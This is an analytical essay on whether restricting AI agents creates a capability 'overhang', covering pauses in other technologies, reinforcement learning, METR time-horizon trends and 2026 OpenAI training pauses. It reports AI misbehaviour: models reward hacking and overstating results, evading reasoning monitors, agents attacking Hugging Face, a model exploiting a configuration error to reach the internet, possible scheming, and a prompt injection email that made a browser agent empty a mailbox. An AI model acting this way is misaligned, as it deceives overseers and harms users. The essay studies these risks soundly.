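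RobertM replied that the commenter had ignored his main point. He argued that Nvidia plans its production around expected demand, and that AI companies would not keep raising their budgets on a smooth curve through a pause of, say, ten years. He also took the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers were cautious even during a boom. Others in the thread thought that demand would hold up, since people also buy the chips for video games and for running existing models, and that existing commitments would keep hardware research going for some years. One commenter thought a pause would put people off joining the field only if it lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue. Another estimated that pausing only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang in place.

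Later figures on who uses the chips support the commenters, at least for a short pause. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Part of their share also goes to serving customers, which a ban on training would not stop. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, so their share of new orders is larger than their share of existing chips, and chipmakers plan for new orders.

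Construction times strengthen the overhang argument if people expect a short pause, and RobertM's argument if they expect a long one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the construction time at about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory, two years for a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, and four to five years for Hyperion, a still larger data centre that Meta is building. A company halfway through such a project would be unlikely to cancel it over a six-month pause, so the building would be ready when the pause ended. However, a short pause also leaves less progress to catch up on. If a pause were long enough for companies to cancel projects, no amount of money could quickly replace the missing data centres afterwards.

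### Unused chips and unbuilt scaffolds

This exchange was about training runs. Agents differ from them in several ways, some of which suggest a larger jump and others a smaller one. Chips improve and accumulate during a pause in training because other customers pay for them, but no stock of agent tools builds up during a ban on agents, because nobody writes the missing scaffolds, trains models on long tasks or collects records of agents' mistakes. This suggests that progress would resume at the old pace, so the jump would be smaller.

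The language model, however, is the closer counterpart to the chips. Companies would keep improving models for chat, search and writing, and when the ban ended, anyone could put those models into a loop. Even a crude scaffold can do more with a better model, which makes a larger jump more likely.

Scaffolds also take little work to build, which shortens the recovery. The SWE-bench team needed only 100 lines of code for a working agent. A developer who did no work on agents from 2023 to 2026 could catch up on scaffolding in days. How much that developer could then achieve depends on how much of the models' skill comes from post-training on long tasks, which a ban might also have prevented.

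Products for particular industries would take longer, because they involve the kind of steps RobertM had in mind, which must happen in order. A company that wants an agent to handle insurance claims can't persuade its lawyers until it knows where the agent fails. The work may still take less time than it would have without a ban, since a stronger model fails less often, as StackBlitz found with its app-building agent.

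Income from agents helps fund better models, and agents increasingly help build them. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) names general-purpose models and the scaffolds around them, such as Codex and Claude Code, as the two areas behind most of the current activity in AI. A ban that removed the income from agents would leave less money for training models, and if it also applied inside AI companies, it would slow their research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a deliberate slowdown of this kind. One of its options would let companies use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier, and it projects that this would slow progress most at the highest levels of capability. A ban on AutoGPT in 2023 would not have slowed GPT-4's successors in this way, but a broad ban today would slow the models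 too, making both the overhang and the later jump smaller.

Knowledge, however, can speed recovery, because a ban does not erase what people have already published. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, concedes that such an agreement could produce "dry tinder", a phrase Christiano used in much the same way. Unused computing power would build up and could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement dissolved. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* extends this concern to software, arguing that a country that broke the agreement could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using all the banned techniques. Scaffolds are techniques of this kind. If thousands of people still know how to build agents when a ban ends, recovery can begin the same day.

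Forethought adds that the number of projects able to make a fast advance grows during the slowdown, as more companies and countries acquire the chips and software. For agents this number would be far larger, since anyone with access to a strong model can write a scaffold. The harm from this buildup also depends on what would have happened without the slowdown. If a fast and catastrophic takeoff was already almost certain, making it faster can add little harm. If shortages of computing power would have prevented a fast takeoff, and the risk of catastrophe was only 10%, a long slowdown that removes those shortages could greatly increase the risk.

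Recovery is even faster when a ban binds only some developers, because the others keep working and the latecomers can copy them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American laboratories' advantage in computing power should put Chinese ones about 13 months behind. Chinese companies recover around 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models. That happens to match Christiano's half, but it measures how much a follower gains from a leader that is still advancing, and there would be no such leader to copy after a ban that held everywhere.

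A clawback of 0.5 looks low for a ban on scaffolds alone, because the models would keep improving, the missing scaffolds would take days or weeks to write, and most of the remaining delay would come from fitting agents to particular jobs. For a ban that also covered post-training and cut deeply into AI companies' income, 0.5 could easily be too high. If late days are worth double, those two bans fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

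### Pauses in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger's short answer to the title question of AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) was "No." He reviewed several hundred graphs of technical progress from a 135-entry database and 21 case studies. He was looking for a steady trend that paused because of an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and then grew rapidly back to the trend because an input had kept improving during the pause.

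Only the land speed record came close to returning to its old trend. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and apart from a new record in 1947 it did not properly resume until 1963. That year a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the gap, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports that the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-powered vehicle, and by 164 afterwards. The burst lasted about two years and did not quite reach the old trend. Heninger noted that fast cars attract little money, and thought that somebody would have tried a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

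Two other graphs show slow progress followed by a jump, as an overhang would produce, but no law or war had held either technology back. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then rose sharply to its old trend only because one new generation of cable needed three separate changes before it worked at all. Particle accelerators improved in bursts as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits.

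An outside cause, Prohibition, interrupted legal alcohol production in the United States from 1920 to 1933. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so a sudden drop in production costs seems unlikely. He also considered nuclear power, where tighter safety rules reversed a fall in construction costs during the 1960s. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules could cut costs by a factor of ten. Heninger pointed out that if they expected the delay to be fully made up, they would have to predict a fall by a factor of a million.

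Several readers thought he had found overhangs and refused to count them. One argued that nuclear engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built, and that under looser rules the industry would grow slowly while it rebuilt itself, then faster. This fairly describes partial catch-up, and it also illustrates RobertM's argument that the people and factories disappear while a restriction lasts.

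Another reader proposed the interwar navies. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 limited battleships, and the treaty system lapsed in 1936. The United States entered the Second World War with seven full-sized aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. By 1945 it had the equivalent of 61 full-sized carriers, counting each escort carrier as 30% of one, which was more than eight times as many. Designers had kept improving aircraft during the treaty years, so the new ships carried far better planes than carriers built in the 1920s would have. Of the historical cases, this one looks most like a ban on agents during which the models keep improving.

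Heninger looked into whether naval treaties had caused an overhang and was not persuaded. He found a dataset on the total tonnage of navies that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A blogger on naval history then convinced him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with supply ships and were wrong by a factor of about ten in places. Heninger could find no other dataset accurate to within a factor of two. The size of a navy also depends mostly on how threatened a country feels. The blogger argued that America built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan, and would not have built thirty full-sized ones in peacetime, with or without the treaties.

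The war explains most of the growth, but a weaker version of the reader's argument still holds. A country can expand very quickly if it has a reason to hurry when a restriction ends, and a restriction on AI might well end because of a crisis. However, Heninger expected most restrictions to last, which would leave any overhang unused.

Heninger's negative result is weaker than several hundred graphs suggest. Very few of the technologies went through a pause that had an outside cause and later ended, and only those few can show whether catch-up happens. The land speed record showed partial catch-up, Prohibition is unclear because it left no usable prices, and nuclear power cannot count either way because the restrictions never ended. His conclusion that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban is plausible, but it rests more on his explanations than on his data.

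One of those explanations is very useful for judging agents. He argued that an input keeps improving through a ban if the banned technology makes up only a small part of the input's market. Record-breaking cars used almost none of the world's jet engines, so jet engines improved regardless. Agents were a similarly small part of the market for language models in 2023. Most people used the models for chat, and a ban on AutoGPT would have cost OpenAI very little. Now that agents are a central product, banning them would reduce demand for models much as a ban on passenger flights would have reduced demand for jet engines. On this point, the case against restricting agents is weaker today than when Zvi made it.

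Looking only for bans also misses overhangs that form through neglect. Second Thoughts describes the current AI boom as one. Before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and these were easy to adapt for training language models. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. Once companies saw what language models were worth, the world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold in a little over four years. Although nobody had restricted anything beforehand, this example from AI itself supports Christiano's view that a field can grow explosively when its inputs have built up for other reasons.

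### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI development has since had two real pauses, both very short. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the form of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while continuing smaller runs and evaluations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that it gave no date for resuming the suspended work. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after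 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October.

Neither pause lasted long enough for a rebound to be measurable. If OpenAI had made up a full two-week delay over the following three months, it would have progressed only about 15% faster than normal, a difference too small to distinguish from the usual variation in the pace of AI research. Conditions favoured recovery, since OpenAI kept its staff and chips and had strong reasons to hurry.

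OpenAI restarted with tighter limits on network access, stricter isolation for untrusted code, and monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. The company said meeting the new standards had caused significant costs and delays to its most advanced research. Heninger had described the same pattern in genetics, where scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed the following year under strict guidelines. When some restrictions stay in place after a pause, part of the lost speed never returns, and the clawback is smaller than a formula based only on the length of the pause would give.

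## Whether agents' ability comes from scaffolds or from training

A ban on AutoGPT in 2023 would have stopped people from writing scaffolds, whereas OpenAI's pause in August 2026 applied to reinforcement learning, a kind of training. If agents' ability comes mostly from scaffolds, a ban on scaffolds leaves many good programs unwritten, and people can write them quickly once it ends. If the ability comes mostly from training, the same ban holds back little, so ability jumps little when it ends. The unused potential is then in post-training that nobody has done. Releasing it takes control of the model's weights, a lot of chips and a large collection of practice tasks, and few organisations have all three.

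### Christiano and Habryka in 2023

Alongside the overhang argument in his July 2023 post, Christiano said he thought agents built from language models were an unusually safe kind of powerful AI, because each part does a job that people can understand and passes on its result in a form they can read. An agent like AutoGPT pursues a goal by taking steps that a human who understood the goal would rate highly, so the model's predictions of what people would accept affect every step. ChaosGPT's peaceful helper agent had been a small example of this in April 2023.

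Christiano had other reasons too. A good scaffold lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and he thought weaker models were less likely to behave well in training while hiding other goals. Dividing a job into readable parts gives people more places to check the work and step in. He also thought such agents might become as useful as humans before they showed serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend, such as by tampering with the test.

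Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He knew of almost no task where splitting the work into readable pieces beat a good prompt, and he pointed out that AutoGPT did not work. He expected developers to train models "end to end" instead, rewarding whole attempts at long tasks in complicated, game-like environments. The models would then learn to plan internally and would be hard to inspect. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop.

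Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to performance. He guessed that it would matter less than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that had turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft with an elaborate scaffold and did worse when its makers removed parts of the scaffold. Habryka agreed that this was a good example, but suspected that Voyager relied on its scaffold mostly because people outside OpenAI could only write scaffolds. He thought OpenAI itself would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and a little scaffolding.

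Christiano did not oppose reinforcement learning, but he cared about what earned the reward. He wanted to get good results from readable steps and then train the model on them. Under his preferred method, an overseer reads the reasons for a proposed action and rates it, and the reward depends on that rating rather than on the action's consequences. A commenter warned that if the overseer was itself a language model, the agent might learn to exploit the overseer's weaknesses.

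### How training moves planning into the model

Suppose a developer wants an agent that fixes software bugs. One common form of reinforcement learning works like this:

1. The developer puts the model in a simple loop with a command line, and gives it a bug along with tests that can check the fix.
2. The model makes several attempts, say eight. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. In one it writes a plan first, in another it starts editing at once, and in a third it keeps repeating a command that fails.
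3. The tests give each finished attempt a score of 1 if the fix works and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
5. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the text of the successful attempts becomes more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely.
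6. It repeats all this on thousands of other bugs.

If *rᵢ* is the score of attempt *i* and *r̄* is the group's average, the adjustment is roughly proportional to

Σ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(attempt *i*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote in that attempt, and ∇ is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest.

If attempts that start with a plan pass more often during training, the model learns to plan without being told to. It similarly learns to rerun the tests and to give up on an approach that keeps failing. In 2023, programmers tried to supply these habits through scaffold features such as BabyAGI's task list and AutoGPT's reply form. A trained model writes a list when a list helps, so the scaffold needs to do little more than run commands and return the results. This largely explains why a 100-line program could fix most of the bugs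 in a benchmark in 2025.

It also explains Habryka's worry about inspection. BabyAGI's program takes the next task from the list, so a person who deletes a task changes what the agent does. A trained agent's plan is text that the model writes for itself. Only the tests determine the reward, so training doesn't require the model to follow its plan. A trick that passes the tests also gets the same reward as a real fix.

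This kind of training can only build on things the model already does occasionally. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that fixes a kind of bug once in a thousand tries will succeed at least once in only 0.8% of groups of eight. If it fixes the bug once in twenty tries, 34% of groups will contain a success. A better underlying model can therefore learn from many tasks from which its predecessor learned almost nothing.

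### How the predictions turned out

Habryka was right about the method, while Christiano was right about much of what the resulting agents look like.

| Prediction in 2023 | Made by | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The gaps between answering at once, reasoning in steps and using tools will widen | Christiano | Right |
| End-to-end training will make a marginal difference, probably smaller than RLHF | Christiano | Wrong for coding and maths |
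| Models trained this way will still reason in steps people can follow and use tools made for people | Christiano | Mostly right |
| There is a 50% chance that dividing a task among separate calls to the model will help as much as step-by-step reasoning | Christiano | Helps on some tasks, harms others |
| Agents could become as useful as humans before serious reward hacking | Christiano | Wrong |
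| Developers will do more end-to-end training, and it will make a big difference | Habryka | Right |
| Written reasoning will become less faithful, and reasoning inside the model will take over | Habryka | First half partly right, second half not so far |
| The code that agents write for sub-problems will become less readable | Habryka, though he would not bet on it | Unclear |

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, is evidence for both men's views. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that o1 could do programming tasks that take a human 40 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4. Reasoning in steps had become far more valuable, as Christiano expected, but mainly because of the kind of training he thought would matter little.

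The same training drove later progress in coding and maths, where software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which lists one researcher's best guesses as of April, also describes progress in 2025 as concentrated on skills that suit reinforcement learning.

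Christiano's prediction about reward hacking clearly failed. By April 2026, Redwood Research considered models reasonably likely to cheat on very hard tasks or during long unsupervised runs, and found that they often overstated their results and played down errors. Models were also not yet as useful as human staff. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested on work from the research group Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of employees. However, Christiano was describing agents made of readable steps, which developers mostly did not build.

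The evidence is mixed on whether models' written reasoning matches their actual thinking. Redwood Research thought it did so reasonably well for OpenAI's models and much less well for Anthropic's. Neither company's models had replaced written reasoning with an internal code. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi thinks monitors that also see the model's actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage, at least for now.

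In a later exchange under the same post, a commenter told Habryka that his forecast was largely false because models are poor at linking several facts without writing anything down. Habryka replied that they can solve many hard problems even when they must answer immediately, and need to write out their reasoning only at the edge of their ability. Christiano had also expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty as models learned to answer them immediately. The remaining disagreement is about the hardest tasks, for which models still write out their reasoning.

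Nobody has really tested Christiano's claim about safety, because that would require an agent made of readable steps that is as capable as today's trained agents. His reasons are plausible, but large scaffolds can also create dangers. Redwood Research estimated about a 0.5% chance that Anthropic's best internal model was coherently scheming against the company. It estimated about an 8% chance of incidents in which some copy of a leading model seriously pursues a badly wrong goal, mostly because such goals might emerge when many agents run together for a long time.

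Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, now sounds much more worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking personally, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" of an enormous disaster within six months. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

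If unused ability builds up and then comes out all at once, a long record of what agents can do should contain a jump. METR's time horizon is the best record available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human a time *t*. It can be written as

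*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)ᵏ has to be 1/4. If *k* is 0.6, that happens at about a tenth of *h*, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon would manage only one-hour tasks four times out of five.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes much faster than a human would. It is also not a sharp limit. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

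In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a human at least eight hours.

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

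METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the overall figure for version 1.1 uses their old estimates. The trend since 2023 got faster mainly because METR changed the tasks. Estimates for GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose, although the models had not changed. A difference of about a month between two doubling times may therefore reflect only the choice of tasks.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
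|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
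| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The figures for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee and the rest from METR's January release. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that March, so its current estimates for the older models differ somewhat.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is the last informative one on these tasks, and it is very uncertain. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could measure the limit of its ability. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

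METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the doubling times of 89 and 131 days in version 1.1, so the exponential trend has continued.

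### One bend in 2024

The horizon rose only from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 5 minutes for GPT-4o in the year after AutoGPT appeared. It then rose eightfold in seven months, to 40 minutes for o1.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* (2025) tested whether the trend had changed. For every possible date of a change, the test measures how much better two straight lines fit the data than one, then selects the date with the largest improvement. Trying many dates makes a good fit by chance more likely, so the test uses a stricter threshold for significance than usual. The best date was the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when the doubling time fell from about eight months to about five. A break that strong would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The test found no later break in the data, which ran to late 2025.

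Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out six months before o1 and was not a reasoning model, so the bend seems to have started with a better model and then continued because of reasoning training. But with so few models, the test cannot reliably distinguish between two dates six months apart.

Part of the bend may also come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turned out to be hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing thirty-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more progress. Most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes lies between the time horizons of GPT-4o and o1. The eightfold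 rise is real in METR's units, but it exaggerates how much the models improved.

The trend on METR's chart did not bend after any new scaffold appeared. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR chooses the scaffold for each model itself and would not automatically use a better one written by someone else. If Claude Code had made agents far more capable, the chart might not have shown it. But METR's own experiments with fixed models, including one with Claude Code, found that changing the scaffold made little difference.

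### The "coding overhang" of December 2025

*Are We In A Coding Overhang?* was a response to a post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the past year's tools. He had called the output of coding agents "slop" in a podcast published only that October. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that he had not opened an ordinary code editor for a month. He later counted 259 accepted sets of changes in 30 days, which added about 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, all written by Claude Code with Opus 4.5. He added that new colleagues often used the model best because they didn't remember what older models couldn't do.

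This is an overhang in the sense that programmers had capable agents but had not learned to use them. Some commenters thought scaffolds could also improve a lot. One got better code just by asking Claude Code to review its own work, and thought companies' ways of working were an even larger obstacle.

But Cherny had a reason to promote his product, and many of the changes may have been small. Another programmer described an afternoon in which Opus 4.5 could not design a way to resume a user's session after a lost connection. When given a correct plan, it left out the crucial step, and only the tests revealed the omission.

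The timing suggests that a better model caused the excitement. Claude Code had been available since February 2025, but one commenter recalled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model at the time, was barely usable. Opus 4.5 came out about a month before Karpathy's post, and its 5.3-hour time horizon fit the existing trend on METR's chart. Steady progress can still feel sudden if an agent becomes reliable enough to trust within a few months, because users then change their habits quickly.

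### Has progress bent again?

A second bend in the trend may have begun in October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and studied test scores for its models, including three internal ones that are better than any the public has seen. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the scores began rising about twice as fast around that month. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a best estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

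If only the public models are counted, the same data could show a one-time jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change in the speed of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that this reading was valid until the internal models were added. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Any jump probably came from the main training run, since Redwood Research expected much of Mythos's improvement to come from more or better training at that stage.

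Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index also covers only tasks with easily checked answers. Infobae notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

Public figures show a smaller change. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which is about 17% faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record eight days after Fable's release. The five-point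 gain equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year. The newest models are therefore somewhat ahead of the trend, but one step of this size does not establish a new trend.

Everyday work suggests much shorter horizons than METR's. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. The 46% rate implies a horizon of around three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

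In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is right that a one-week horizon does not mean agents can replace a researcher for a week. The chart is still useful for finding jumps, because a consistent overstatement would not hide a sudden change in the trend.

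### The potential left in post-training

Reasoning models are the clearest case so far of a post-training overhang. GPT-4's successors already had much of the knowledge they needed, and within months a new training method enabled them to do useful work for far longer stretches. The delay came from developers having to discover the method, not from a ban. Anyone starting after a ban today would already know it.

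The 2024 bend gives a rough idea of how large an overhang a ban on this training might have created. If reinforcement learning caused the whole bend, then without it the horizon would have kept doubling every eight months instead of every five. Between June 2024 and December 2026, it would have grown about 13-fold instead of 64-fold, and agents that can now do a week's work would be able to do about a day's. The overhang could be smaller than this, because better underlying models also contributed to the bend. It could also be larger, because a strict ban would have stopped older kinds of post-training too, and those had helped GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffolds did.

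Developers could probably recover much of that fivefold difference quickly. The method is familiar, and models that had kept improving during the ban would, from the start, succeed at harder tasks often enough to learn from them. Redwood Research expected better main training runs to increase the gains from reinforcement learning. But developers would still have to build thousands of realistic tasks with reliable tests and pay for long practice runs. Reinforcement learning for today's agents takes a much larger share of the budget than the cheap extra training of 2023 did, so repeating it would not be a small investment.

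Some of agents' potential goes unused today even without restrictions. Training has prepared models poorly for directing large teams of agents. Redwood Research describes models that become convinced a task is impossible, or give their helpers overly specific instructions based on guesses. Models are further behind at work that needs judgement, because developers have no quick test they can reward models for passing. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. If someone finds a good way to reward judgement, agents could improve at such work as suddenly as they did at coding, and a ban on scaffolds would not prevent it.

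## Whether early experience with weak agents makes later ones safer

Premise 5 is that a quick rise in what agents can do is worse than a gradual rise to the same level. A gradual rise gives people time to learn from weak agents, but this only helps if what they learn still holds for strong ones.

Incidents with weak agents may frighten people into acting, as Zvi hoped when he wrote about fire alarms. This makes later agents safer only if people notice the incidents and respond with measures that last and that also work on much more capable agents. Developers also learn practical things from weak agents, such as how attackers trick them and which monitors catch them misbehaving. These lessons carry over if strong agents fail in the same ways, or if the methods that found faults in weak agents also find new faults in strong ones.

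Using agents may help the public understand them, provided that people learn how agents are likely to develop as well as what they can do today. AutoGPT got stuck in loops, and anyone who concluded from it that agents in general do so was badly wrong about the agents of 2026.

Society may also adapt, through better security, new habits and new laws. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for spreading AI widely on these grounds. They compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. Cars change slowly enough for a road or a traffic law to stay useful for decades, but the length of task that agents can complete doubles in under four months, so adaptation to one generation of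 agents may be out of date by the next.

### Anthropic's early release of computer use

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer through its screen. The model worked out from a screenshot how many pixels to move the cursor, and the surrounding software made the click and took the next screenshot. Anthropic had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and it generalized to other software faster than the company's researchers expected.

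Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, and each level requires stricter safeguards than the one below. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only level 2, while levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says that computer use might make a future model at level 3 or 4 more dangerous, so Anthropic thought it better to introduce the skill at level 2 and start on its problems before the stakes were too high. It also describes computer use as mainly a way for AI systems to apply skills they already had, which is very close to the idea of an agent overhang.

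The agent was weak. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), it completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, and 22% when it could take more steps. People generally complete 70 to 75%, and the next-best AI system completed less than 8%. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, the agent accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. In another, it left a programming task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

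In guidance quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, Anthropic still advised users to run the agent on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and the internet, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. Because the agent failed about six in seven test tasks, it could do little damage, but Anthropic also could not learn much from it about how a competent agent goes wrong.

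### Two years of prompt injection

Early experience with weak agents could teach Anthropic about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an agent in a web page, email or document. Whatever an agent reads goes into the same prompt as the user's goals, so the model can mistake the attacker's text for an instruction to follow. Anthropic's safety staff identified this risk when the company released computer use.

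In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 paying users an agent that worked inside the Chrome browser. Its testers had first tried 123 attacks on the agent, and 23.6% succeeded when it had no special safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the security team wanted messages deleted, and the agent emptied the user's mailbox without asking. New safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%.

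A year later, Anthropic opened the browser agent to all paying customers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test worked on the company's newest models, so Anthropic switched to a harder test with attacks from professional security testers.

| Test | Model | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser pilot, August 2025 | Claude | 23.6% | 11.2% |
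| Computer use by screen, February 2026, one attempt | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | – |
| The same, within 200 attempts | Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Harder browser test, August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
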